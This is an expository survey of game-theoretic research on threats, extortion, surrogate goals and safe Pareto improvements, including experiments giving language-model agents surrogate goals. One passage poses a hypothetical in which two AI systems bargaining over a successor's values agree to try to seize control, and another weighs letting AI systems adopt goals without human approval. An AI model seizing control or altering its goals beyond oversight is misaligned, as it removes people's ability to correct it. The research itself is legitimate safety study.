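Without commitments, the ally would go right and the target would go left. The threatener foresees this and goes right, which gives (3, 4, 4).

Suppose the threatener can commit first and the target second. The threatener commits to going left unless the target commits to going right. If the target refuses, the threatener goes left, the ally goes right, and the target gets 1. The target gets 2 by giving in, so it commits to going right, and the payoffs are (4, 2, 1). The threat works only because the target can commit. The threatener moves before the target, so it can respond to the target's commitment but not to its move.

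The ally can protect the target by committing, before either of the other two does, to go left if the threatener makes that threat. Defiance would then give (2, 3, 2), so the target would defy the threat, because it prefers 3 to the 2 it would get by giving in. The threatener would get 2 instead of 3, so it doesn't make the threat.

The ally can't help the target by committing last, because by then the target has already decided whether to defy the threat. If the target has defied it, the ally gets 3 by going right and 2 by going left, so it goes right and the target gets 1. The target expects this and gives in. In this model, anyone who wants to protect targets, such as a legislature that outlaws extortion, has to act before the threatener commits.

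Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that if commitments by some group of agents can change the outcome of a game, letting one more agent commit after them can't make the game safe from such changes. They also show that it is computationally hard to determine whether commitments can change a given game's outcome, except in simple cases such as two-player games where both players see every move.

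Landis and Schwartzbach apply the idea to two published smart contracts that hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. In one of them, a buyer who falsely denies receiving the goods loses a deposit. Suppose the goods are worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 50 and the deposit is 30. The seller could bind itself to send nothing unless the buyer binds itself to make a false complaint. A buyer who gives in ends up with 20, which is better than no deal. But the seller gets the same payoff as in an honest sale, so the attack depends on their assumption that a seller who earns the same either way would rather hurt the buyer. The other contract sends disputes to an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes. The seller would risk losing such a dispute, so it has no reason to provoke one.

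### Surrogate goals

Even if the theory doesn't determine who will give way, it may still be possible to make failed threats less destructive. Tobias Baumann (2017) suggested doing this with a surrogate goal. This is an extra goal that a person gives to an agent acting for them, so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the person cares about.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could have told his agent to mind Alice burning $100 of her own money as much as it minds the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent will be as likely to give in as before. If it refuses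 and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

In the standard example, the surrogate threat would be that the threatener destroys 10 of its own.

| | Ordinary threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Target's agent complies** | (40, -40) | (40, -40) |
| **Agent refuses, threatener executes** | (-10, -100) | (-10, 0) |

The agent behaves as if the surrogate harm were worth -100, so its critical risk is still 0.4. The threatener's break-even probability is still 0.2. If the agent refuses three times in ten and the threatener always carries out its threat when refused, the target loses an average of 58 with ordinary threats and 28 with surrogate threats. The threatener gains an average of 25 either way.

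That last figure is also a problem because it gives the threatener no reason to switch to the surrogate threat. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. But if Alice ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps because she didn't understand it, his agent would respond to her threats differently from how he wanted. He could instead choose a surrogate threat that the threatener loses slightly less by carrying out. If it lost 9 instead of 10, its break-even probability would fall from 0.2 to about 0.18, so it could demand slightly more.

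The threatener must also believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. Bob knows that burning Alice's money doesn't hurt him, so once she has made the threat, he would like his agent to refuse. He therefore has to commit to the surrogate goal, just as he would have to commit to a refusal policy. Unlike a refusal policy, a surrogate goal takes nothing away from the threatener, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't have to estimate how likely Alice is to threaten him, as he would if he tried to buy her off in advance.

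### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained. For example, two countries that would have fought over a territory might avoid the fighting by holding a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as the war would have.

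The word "safe" matters because people often disagree about what would happen without an agreement. In the game of chicken, two drivers could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves. But if each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will see the coin toss as an improvement. Even a driver who doubts that the other will swerve has a reason to claim to believe it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for agreements that avoid this problem by leaving the contest as it was and improving every possible result. Their example is a version of chicken in which the second driver can also concede.

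| | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First dares** | (-9, -9) | (5, 1) | (8, 0) |
| **First swerves** | (1, 5) | (3, 3) | (8, 0) |

The second driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it won't concede. The drivers now agree to decide the matter by playing a token game. Each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they have bound themselves to carry out whatever the agreement says about each pair of answers. The agreement gives them these payoffs:

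| | Second writes "swerve" | Second writes "dare" |
|---|---|---|
| **First writes "dare"** | (5, 3) | (-2, -2) |
| **First writes "swerve"** | (4, 4) | (3, 5) |

If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second swerves and the first pays them 3, which changes the payoffs from (8, 0) to (5, 3). If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of -2 each.

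Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. In the mixed equilibrium of either game, for instance, each driver dares one time in six. But each result is at least as good for both drivers as it was in the original game. The agreement still includes some crashes, because removing them would make daring more attractive.

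Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, state the two assumptions behind this kind of argument. One is that players will ignore strictly worse options, like conceding. The other is that they will play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Both are standard in game theory. They could fail for people who drive more recklessly when a crash is less serious, even if the other stakes are lower too.

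### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues work out when each side would want to use such an improvement, in a setting where programs can read each other. They give each player a renegotiation program, which contains the program the player would otherwise have used, called its default. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, use the default.
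2. If it does, work out what would happen if both used their defaults.
3. If the result would be wasteful, check whether both programs propose the same improvement on it.
4. If they do, carry out the improvement. If they don't, act as the defaults would have acted.

In the meeting example, both programs might propose slot 3 whenever their defaults would pick different slots. Two inflexible defaults would then lead to (1, 1) instead of (0, 0).

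The improvement can fall short of a full settlement. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues work, published a research agenda in 2026 on safe Pareto improvements between AI systems. In one example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and if they can't agree, one will set off a doomsday device. Using renegotiation programs, they make the same demands but agree that if these clash, both will try to seize control without using the device.

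DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player expects to do at least as well by adding renegotiation to its default program, provided it is certain that the other side won't punish it for doing so. Not punishing it means that if the two programs don't renegotiate, the other program treats the player's program exactly as it would have treated the default. The player then loses nothing when renegotiation doesn't happen, and when both programs propose the same improvement, both players do at least as well as before. The result holds even if the players are wrong about which programs they will face. It does not show that they expect to gain, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an indifferent player will choose to renegotiate.

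### Which improvement to choose

The players still have to propose the same improvement, and they may want different ones. In the meeting example, the first player wants to replace a clash with (3, 1) and the second with (1, 3). Oesterheld and Conitzer noticed this difficulty in 2022 and called it the selection problem. It looks much like the bargaining problem that the improvement was supposed to make less harmful.

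DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes. The first player can accept anything from (1, 1) to (3, 1), all of which give the second player exactly 1. The second can likewise accept anything from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two sets overlap at (1, 1), so the players meet in slot 3. This gives neither player a reason to demand more, because the outcomes each one adds give the other no more than 1. Each program's set can also depend on the other's, so that a player offers (1, 1) only where it wouldn't replace an outcome that player prefers.

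In general, this method guarantees each player the worst payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, so no player ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. The result holds only if each player is certain that the other side won't respond to the added outcomes by withdrawing better ones.

The value of the guarantee depends on the game. If two bargainers can divide 100 in any proportion, giving in completely means getting 0, so the guarantee protects them from a war that would lose them 50 each but not from leaving the 100 unclaimed. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players may have no incentive to agree on anything better than this minimum.

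### Whether demands would rise

In the standard example, the efficient outcomes are (0, 0) and (40, -40), so the method would guarantee the threatener 0 and the target -40. A target that refused a committed threatener might, for instance, destroy the 40 and suffer no further harm. But a target that knew this in advance would have no reason to comply, because it would lose 40 either way. It would refuse every time, and the threatener would get nothing.

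Bargainers who make rival demands have a similar incentive. In the earlier example of dividing 100, they demanded 60 less often when each would lose a further 50 in a clash, and this left both slightly better off. An agreement that removed the loss would leave both slightly worse off if they responded by demanding 60 more often. A safe Pareto improvement is therefore safe only if the parties keep making the demands they would have made without it.

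The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts this objection and compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. It replies that agents can refuse to take part unless the other side's demands meet some condition. It considers two:

- Participation independence: an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement.
- Foreknowledge independence: an agent makes the same demands whatever it believed beforehand about whether the other side would take part.

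Renegotiation programs can meet the first condition, because their defaults make the same demands of every program. But someone could still choose a more aggressive default because they expect renegotiation to make any conflict less harmful, which the second condition rules out. The Center leaves open which condition agents would insist on. The second seems much harder to verify, since it depends on what an agent believed when it set its demands.

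It may help if Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal first and then lets it decide how to bargain, because the agent then has something to lose from surrogate threats and so has a reason to be careful. If he decides how it should bargain and adds the surrogate goal later, he makes those decisions knowing that failed threats won't hurt him. For this reason the Center wants AI developers to avoid ruling out surrogate goals by accident. A developer might, for example, forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval, and the system might later face a threat when it can't reach anyone. An exception for such cases would also be risky, because the developer would have to trust the system to recognize when it applies.

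### What counts as the default

Oesterheld has raised another objection to surrogate goals. Even if a surrogate goal leaves Bob better off than his agent's usual response to Alice's threats would, that doesn't show that he should adopt it, because he has other options. He could, for instance, tell his agent to refuse all threats. If Alice would then leave him alone, he would do better than with a surrogate goal.

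In reply, the Center suggests looking for improvements that work for any default, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do. If Bob decides that his agent should refuse threats, he can put that policy inside a renegotiation program and still limit the damage when Alice takes no notice. This seems the right way to close the gap, but it relies on the same assumptions about not being punished. If Alice treats an agent that renegotiates as an easier target, Bob may prefer an agent that doesn't.

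A player that has to move first has a further reason to hesitate, because its decision to renegotiate could reveal private information. For example, a threatener that proposes a way to soften conflict may reveal that it fears conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues note this risk, but their analysis assumes that everyone knows the payoffs and that the players submit their programs at the same time.

### How often improvements exist

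Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often safe Pareto improvements are available. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table compares several kinds of agreement.

| Kind of agreement | Games with an improvement | Games where only one player can gain | Games where the players prefer different improvements |
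|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 2.7% |
| New goals for the players' representatives | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game with burned money | 10.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

Letting the players pay each other makes improvements far more common. But in most of these games only one player can gain, so the other has no positive reason to agree. Payments also make the players more likely to disagree about which improvement to use. Giving representatives new goals, the approach closest to surrogate goals, is possible in few games but rarely leads to such a disagreement.

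These percentages describe random games, which may have little in common with real threats. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that players can make joint binding commitments and pay each other any amount without loss, both of which would be hard for a blackmailer and his victim.

Another scheme works in almost every game where some outcomes have a higher total payoff than others. In the version of chicken without the option to concede, the drivers could agree never to crash. If both write "dare" in the token game, they swerve and get 3 each, but each pays 12 to an outsider, so both end up with -9, the same as in a crash. The outsider buys the right to these payments in advance, and the drivers share the price. If each driver dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the right to the combined payment of 24 is worth 24/36, or about 0.67.

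The outsider then profits when both drivers dare, so the scheme works only if the outsider can't influence the drivers. It also requires that the drivers not bind themselves to dare before the sale, because doing so could make the right look more valuable.

### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could give surrogate goals to agents based on large language models. They created 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person or business, using GPT-4 to write them and then filtering and correcting them by hand. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They wanted a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it would have given in to the ordinary one.

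They compared four methods:

- Prompting: they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: they trained the model further on examples of the responses they wanted.
- Three steps: the model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrote this as an ordinary threat, and then responded to the new version without seeing the original.
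- Three steps with fine-tuning: they also trained the model to do the rewriting.

The three-step method keeps the model from knowing the threat is harmless when it decides whether to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model that knew this would be less inclined to give in, which is the same temptation Bob faces.

Fine-tuning came closest to the desired behaviour, with the three-step method a close second. Prompting did much worse, and this ranking was consistent across the models. Prompting also changed responses to ordinary threats, while the other two methods left them almost unchanged.

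The methods differed more in their side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to test whether the methods had also changed how the models responded to burning money in general. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Prompting changed them by a little over 5 points if the model could reason before answering and by more than 10 if it couldn't, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some standard tests of ability, mostly because it refused to answer more often, while GPT-4's scores didn't fall.

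Several details limit how general the results are. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to adjust their instructions until the models' behavior allowed a comparison. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5 and tested it on about 30 scenarios. With the three-step method, that model refused to rewrite so many threats that they had usable answers for only 55 of the 101.

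The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations behind the leading models of 2026. Oesterheld and colleagues published the results in April 2026 but did the fine-tuning in April 2024. Newer models may follow a written instruction to adopt a surrogate goal much better, so the weak results for prompting are the most likely to be out of date.

Nobody in the experiment played the threatener. The scenarios stated that someone had threatened to burn money, so we can't tell from the results whether real threateners would choose to make that threat, or whether their targets would bargain harder once failed threats had become harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future experiments could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

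## Which threats survive evolution and imitation

Agents can come to make threats, or refuse to give in to them, without reasoning about each other. A kidnapper may copy another kidnapper who collected a ransom, and a family may pay because other families did. Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which successful strategies spread through imitation or inheritance.

Its basic test is evolutionary stability, an idea due to the biologist John Maynard Smith. As Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, explain, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if it does better against itself than any newcomer does against it. If the two do equally well, the established strategy must do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. The replicator dynamic describes how the shares of different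 strategies change over time:

```
rate of change of a strategy's share
    =  share × (its payoff - the population's average payoff)
```

The equation comes from biology, but imitation can produce it too. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson derive it in *Learning To Be Imperfect* (1995) from a model in which agents occasionally compare their payoff with a randomly varying aspiration level and, if they fall short, copy a random member of their own population.

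### Threats among imitators

Suppose members of a population of threateners meet members of a population of targets at random and play the standard example. Threateners either bind themselves and make the threat or stay silent, and targets either comply or refuse. Let x be the share of threateners who make the threat and y the share of targets who comply. The replicator dynamic gives

```
rate of change of x  =  x(1 - x)(50y - 10)
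rate of change of y  =  y(1 - y)(60x)
```

The second rate is never negative. A threatened target loses 60 more by refusing than by complying, and the choice makes no difference to a target that nobody threatens, so compliance spreads as long as anyone makes threats. The first rate is negative while compliance is below 20%, the refusal threshold found earlier. Threats then become rarer, which weakens the pressure on targets to comply. If threats disappear before compliance reaches 20%, refusal survives.

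The outcome therefore depends on which population changes first. Suppose 99% of targets refuse at the start and 20% of threateners make threats. Threats die out, and compliance rises only from 1% to about 4%. But if half the threateners make threats at the start, their share falls to about 29% while compliance climbs to 20%. Threats then become worthwhile again, and eventually every threatener makes them and every target complies. Targets are at a disadvantage because they lose 60 by refusing, while a threatener loses only 10 when a threat fails, so targets have more reason to change.

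When 90% of targets initially refuse, threats die out only if fewer than about 4% of threateners initially make them. That limit rises to about 31% if threateners learn ten times as fast as targets, so targets benefit from learning slowly.

Of the two possible end states, the one where everyone threatens and complies is more secure. A target that refuses there loses 60 and a threatener that stops threatening loses 40, so both soon change back. Where nobody threatens, a target that becomes willing to comply loses nothing. The share of such targets can drift upwards by chance, as people forget why they used to refuse or newcomers never learn why. If that share passes 20%, the next threatener to try a threat will profit, and others will copy it.

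### When mistakes keep refusal alive

Gale and colleagues asked whether rejecting low offers in the ultimatum game can survive when agents keep making mistakes. A low offer works like a committed threat, because the responder must accept it or leave both sides with nothing. The responder's readiness to reject is also a threat, meant to deter low offers, and the responder gives up whatever it was offered by carrying it out. Backward induction predicts that responders will accept any offer and that proposers will offer almost nothing.

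In one set of simulations, players divided 40 units. Each proposer had a fixed offer from 1 to 40, and each responder had a minimum it would accept. All offers and minimums were equally common at first. When players made no mistakes, the population settled on an offer of 9, although backward induction predicts 1.

Gale and colleagues then let a small fraction of agents in each population learn the wrong lesson, for instance by confusing the game with another one:

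```
rate of change of a share
    =  (1 - m) × share × (its payoff - average payoff)
       + m × (share among mistaken agents - share)

m = fraction of the population that is mistaken
```

Low offers made by mistake favor responders who accept them, but responders' own mistakes keep reintroducing those who would refuse. The result depended mainly on how often each side made mistakes relative to the other.

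| Responders' mistakes compared with proposers' | Most common offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| At least ten times as frequent | 9 |
| Equally frequent | 7 |
| A tenth as frequent | 2 or 3 |
| A hundredth as frequent | 1 |

They argue that responders probably do make more mistakes, because people pay less attention when little is at stake, and a responder facing low offers has little to lose. When they made mistake rates depend on the stakes, the most common offer was 9 in every setting they tried from the same starting point. They caution against giving that number much weight, since other kinds of mistakes would change it. The more general finding is that responders can remain ready to reject low offers even though they rarely have to.

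A few stubborn responders are enough to keep proposers offering 9. A proposer who cuts the offer to 8 gains 1 if the responder accepts and loses 31 if the responder refuses, so the cut loses on average if more than about 3% of responders insist on 9. Other threats deter low offers only if many more responders would refuse. Gale and colleagues also studied a small version of the game, in which the proposer can make a fair offer, which gives each player 2, or a low one. The low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and both get 0 if the responder refuses.

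The table compares these cases with the standard example and with a simplified "best shot" game, in which either of two players can pay for something both will use. If the first player pays, it gets 0.4 and the second gets 3.7. If it doesn't, the second player can either pay, which reverses these payoffs, or refuse, which leaves both with 0.

| Attempt to take more | Gain if the other side yields | Loss if it refuses | Share who must refuse to deter it |
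|---|---|---|---|
| Offering 8 instead of 9 in the ultimatum game | 1 | 31 | 3% |
| Low offer in the small version | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Threat in the standard example | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Not paying in the best shot game | 3.3 | 0.4 | 89% |

If agents who make a mistake choose each of their two options half the time, mistakes push the share of refusers towards 50%. That is enough to deter low offers in the small ultimatum game, but refusal lasts there only if responders make mistakes more than about 5.8 times as often as proposers. In the standard example, 50% is too few, so mistakes can't sustain refusal, however often targets make them.

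It could last if mistaken targets refused much more often than they complied, perhaps because they had learned elsewhere never to give in. The next table applies the same equations to the standard example and still assumes that mistaken threateners make threats half the time.

| Mistaken targets who comply | How many times as often targets must make mistakes as threateners |
|---|---|
| None | More than 3 |
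| 5% | More than about 11 |
| 10% | More than 30 |
| 20% or more | Refusal can't last |

Experiments on the two types of game fit this account. In ultimatum experiments, the most common offer is often half the sum, and responders reject many low offers. Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth (1992) found that people playing a fuller version of the best shot game came close to the prediction of backward induction, with the second player paying. They explained the difference as a contest between fairness and strategy. Gale and colleagues think learning can explain the difference without a fixed taste for fairness. In their view, people bring habits to the laboratory from everyday bargaining, where refusing a bad offer often protects a reputation or leaves time to find a better offer. The anger a low offer provokes would then be part of how such a habit works.

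That could explain why offers are higher in experiments than in the simulations. But Gale and colleagues admit that their theory, like those based on fairness, is hard to refute, because they have to choose the starting habits and the kinds of mistakes to suit each experiment. They also expect chance to produce the outcome that backward induction predicts in the very long run, though probably too late to matter in a laboratory.

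### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

An agent can also extort without announcing a threat, through the way it responds to the other side over many rounds. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced a simple way to do this. In the usual version of the game, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0.

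An extortion strategy guarantees its user a fixed multiple of whatever the other player gains above the 1 that both get from mutual defection. With an extortion factor of 3, the average payoffs over a long game satisfy

```
extortioner's average - 1  =  3 × (victim's average - 1)
```

The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. The next table gives a strategy that enforces this relation.

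| Previous round | Payoffs (extortioner, victim) | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change in its cooperation | Extortioner's gain above 1, minus 3 × victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | (3, 3) | 9/13 | -4/13 | -4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | (0, 5) | 0 | -13/13 | -13 |
| Only the victim cooperated | (5, 0) | 7/13 | +7/13 | +7 |
| Both defected | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

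The fourth column compares the extortioner's chance of cooperating next with its current move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The last column is always 13 times the fourth. Over a long game, the changes in the fourth column must average zero, because the extortioner's chance of cooperating can't keep rising or falling. The last column therefore also averages zero, which is the enforced relation, whatever the victim does. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a general proof along these lines.

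If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The victim then averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91. The extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73, which is more than the 3 it would get if both always cooperated.

The victim can't reduce the extortioner's payoff without also reducing its own. If it cooperates at random half the time, it averages 1.52 and the extortioner 2.56. If it always defects, they soon get 1 each. Whenever the victim's payoff rises, the extortioner's rises three times as much. Both payoffs are highest when the victim always cooperates, so yielding is its best response, provided the extortioner never changes its strategy.

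A victim who stops cooperating with the extortioner loses about 0.91 a round, while the extortioner loses about 2.73. This gives the victim a good bargaining position if the extortioner can change its strategy. In the standard example, by contrast, if the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target is hurt far more than the threatener.

Two extortioners do badly together. Each demands three times the other's gain, and both can get that only if both gains are zero. They eventually defect in the same round, and neither cooperates again, so each averages a payoff of 1.

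### Extortioners in a population

Extortioners do badly against each other, which limits how far extortion can spread. The table gives average payoffs to the player on the left. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

| | Against extortioner | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 1 | 3.73 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
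| **Constant cooperator** | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |

A few extortioners among constant cooperators do very well and spread. As they become more common, they meet each other more often, and their share settles at four ninths. Everyone then averages about 2.52, less than the 3 they would all get without extortioners. Tit-for-tat players do as well against extortioners as extortioners do against each other, and much better among themselves, so they can replace a population of extortioners.

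Adami and Hintze show that a strategy can win every match and still die out. They tested a related coercive strategy that holds any opponent to an average payoff of 2. It averages about 2.45 against "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates only if both players made the same choice in the previous round. But win-stay, lose-shift players get 3 when they meet each other, and in the replicator dynamic they drove out the coercive strategy whether it began with 10% of the population or 90%.

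Coercive players could avoid this problem if they used a signal to recognize each other and cooperated among themselves. Adami and Hintze calculated that such players would take over a population of constant defectors if they made up more than 20% of it at the start. The researchers expect the advantage to be short-lived, because other players would evolve ways to imitate or counter the signal.

*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) reports a tournament among 204 strategies in which winning matches again did not mean earning the most points. An extortioner with factor 3 won 86% of its matches but ranked 202nd by points, with 1.81 per round. The top-ranked strategy won only 23% of its matches but scored 2.94 per round. An evolutionary process had trained the best performers to earn as many points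 as possible, and they cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Points in a tournament depend on who else takes part, but it seems clear that extorting everyone does much worse than exploiting only some opponents.

Extortion does better in very small populations, where beating the other players matters more than getting a high score. In a population of two, an extortioner only has to outscore one opponent. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that, in a simplified version of the dilemma, win-stay, lose-shift does better than an extortioner with factor 3 once there are more than four players. When they allowed any strategy that remembers one round, evolution favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten. In larger populations, extortioners were mainly a passing stage. They can spread by chance among constant defectors, because both get the same payoffs there, and then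 give way to more cooperative strategies.

Extortion can also last when the two sides belong to different populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the microbes that live inside them. When the microbes evolved faster, the hosts came to extort them and in one simulation took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. The hosts had to adapt slowly because, once the microbes always cooperate, a host would earn even more by always defecting. Hosts that quickly learned to do this would destroy the cooperation they benefited from.

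Slowness helps victims, as it helped targets in the standard example, and for a similar reason. Suppose a victim keeps playing tit-for-tat whatever the extortioner demands. With any extortion factor above 1, both players get a payoff of 1, whereas an extortioner who switches to tit-for-tat and starts by cooperating gets 3. If the extortioner is the one who learns, it will learn to be fair. *Outlearning extortioners* develops the idea that such unbending strategies can lead to fairness and cooperation.

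In a single population, the strategies that last tend to be generous. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied strategies that reverse the extortioner's rule. If both players score less than they would from mutual cooperation, a generous player accepts the larger shortfall. They proved that in any population of more than two, some generous strategy can displace any extortioner. In a large population, however, a generous strategy resists all newcomers only if its shortfall is at most about twice its opponent's. In simulations that allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, populations spent over 100 times as long near these robust strategies as chance would predict.

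Stewart and Plotkin's proof assumes that payoffs have only a weak effect on which strategies spread. It also concerns a single population whose members play one another, so it doesn't rule out lasting extortion between groups with different roles, such as employers and workers or kidnappers and families.

### How people respond to extortion

Whether people give in to an extortion strategy is a separate question, and the first experiments on it seemed to give conflicting results. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had people play against computer programs using either extortionate or generous strategies. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, the players were first-year biology students in Germany, who played 60 rounds at a tenth of a euro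 per point. The researchers told them only that they would interact with an opponent for many rounds.

The extortionate programs outscored the students they played against but earned less than the generous programs. The students refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate programs, which reduced their own earnings and reduced the programs' earnings by more. Hilbe and colleagues took this refusal as evidence of a strong concern for fairness.

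Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, got the opposite result with 64 students in China. They used the extortion strategy described above and a generous strategy whose payoff falls short of 3 by three times as much as its opponent's does. The payoffs were in the same proportions as before, but the students played 500 rounds and knew their opponent was a computer program.

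| | Extortionate program | Generous program |
|---|---|---|
| Program's average | 2.94 | 2.26 |
| Student's average | 1.70 | 2.75 |
| Student's cooperation, all rounds | 68% | 65% |
| Student's cooperation, first 100 rounds | 56% | 51% |
| Student's cooperation, last 100 rounds | 76% | 72% |

Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3, and none of the generous ones did. The students cooperated about as much with both kinds, so the extortionate programs came out ahead by taking more of the gains.

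The two experiments differed in both length and what the players knew. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports the same results and adds six more groups of 32 students to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Rounds | Did students know the opponent was a program? | Which program earned more? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate |
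| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 500 | No | Generous |
| 60 | No | Generous |

Extortion beat generosity only when students had many rounds and knew they faced a program. The number of rounds matters because the benefit of yielding is hard to discover. Whatever has just happened, defecting is better in the next round. After a round in which both cooperated, for example, Xu and colleagues calculate that a student can expect 3.77 from defecting and 2.08 from cooperating. The reward for cooperating comes later, because the program never cooperates right after the student has defected. A student has to keep cooperating for some time, even when the program defects, to find out that cooperating is better in the long run.

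Students who played 500 rounds without knowing that they faced a program cooperated less and less with the extortioner, so more time alone didn't make them yield. Xu and colleagues suggest that people demand fairness from other people more than from machines. Another possible reason is that punishing a person may change how they behave, whereas punishing a program is pointless. The researchers told both groups that the opponent was fixed, but students who thought it was a person may not have believed that it would never change. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a person known to follow a fixed strategy.

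The comparison also makes extortion look better than it was. Students exploited the generous program by defecting against it about a third of the time, and by Stewart and Plotkin's standard it was too generous to last. Over all 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged slightly less than the 3 per round that steady mutual cooperation would have earned it. Its average rose to 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. An extortioner would therefore have to be patient and never give in, and its victim would have to know that it would never give in.

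Extortion is harder when both sides are people who can change their strategies. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to get more than their share from one another. The players succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, so that the victim's best reply left the extortioner with no reason to change strategy. In the other games, attempts at extortion only made cooperation break down.

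## Threats against agents that learn

An agent can learn to comply with an unannounced threat by suffering harm each time it refuses. Bidders in American auctions of radio licences can threaten each other this way, although the law forbids them to negotiate. Stone and Littman give an example in *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*. Bidder A is winning licence 37 for $1 million and competing with bidder B for licence 63. B then bids $1.1 million for licence 37 and $13,000,037 for licence 63. The bid for licence 37 raises A's costs, and B ends the other bid in 37 to hint that this is punishment for competing for licence 63.

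In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) studied how software agents could make and respond to such threats. They distinguished followers, which look for the best reply to the other side's behaviour and assume that they have no influence on it, from leaders, which take into account how a follower will respond. A leader doesn't need to announce its strategy, because a follower can discover it by trial and error.

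### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone tested two leader strategies, which they called Bully and Godfather. One of their games was a version of chicken with these payoffs:

| | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | (3, 3) | (1.5, 3.5) |
| **Leader defects** | (3.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |

Bully always plays the action that gives it the highest payoff once the learner has found its best reply. If Bully cooperated, the learner would defect and Bully would get 1.5. If Bully defects, the learner does best to cooperate, and Bully gets 3.5. Bully therefore defects in every round whatever the learner does, which makes this an unconditional commitment rather than a threat.

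Godfather looks for an outcome that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves. Each can guarantee itself 1.5 by cooperating, and mutual cooperation gives both more than that. Godfather cooperates in the first round and after every round in which the learner cooperated. If the learner defects, Godfather defects in the next round, which holds the learner to at most 1.5 in that round.

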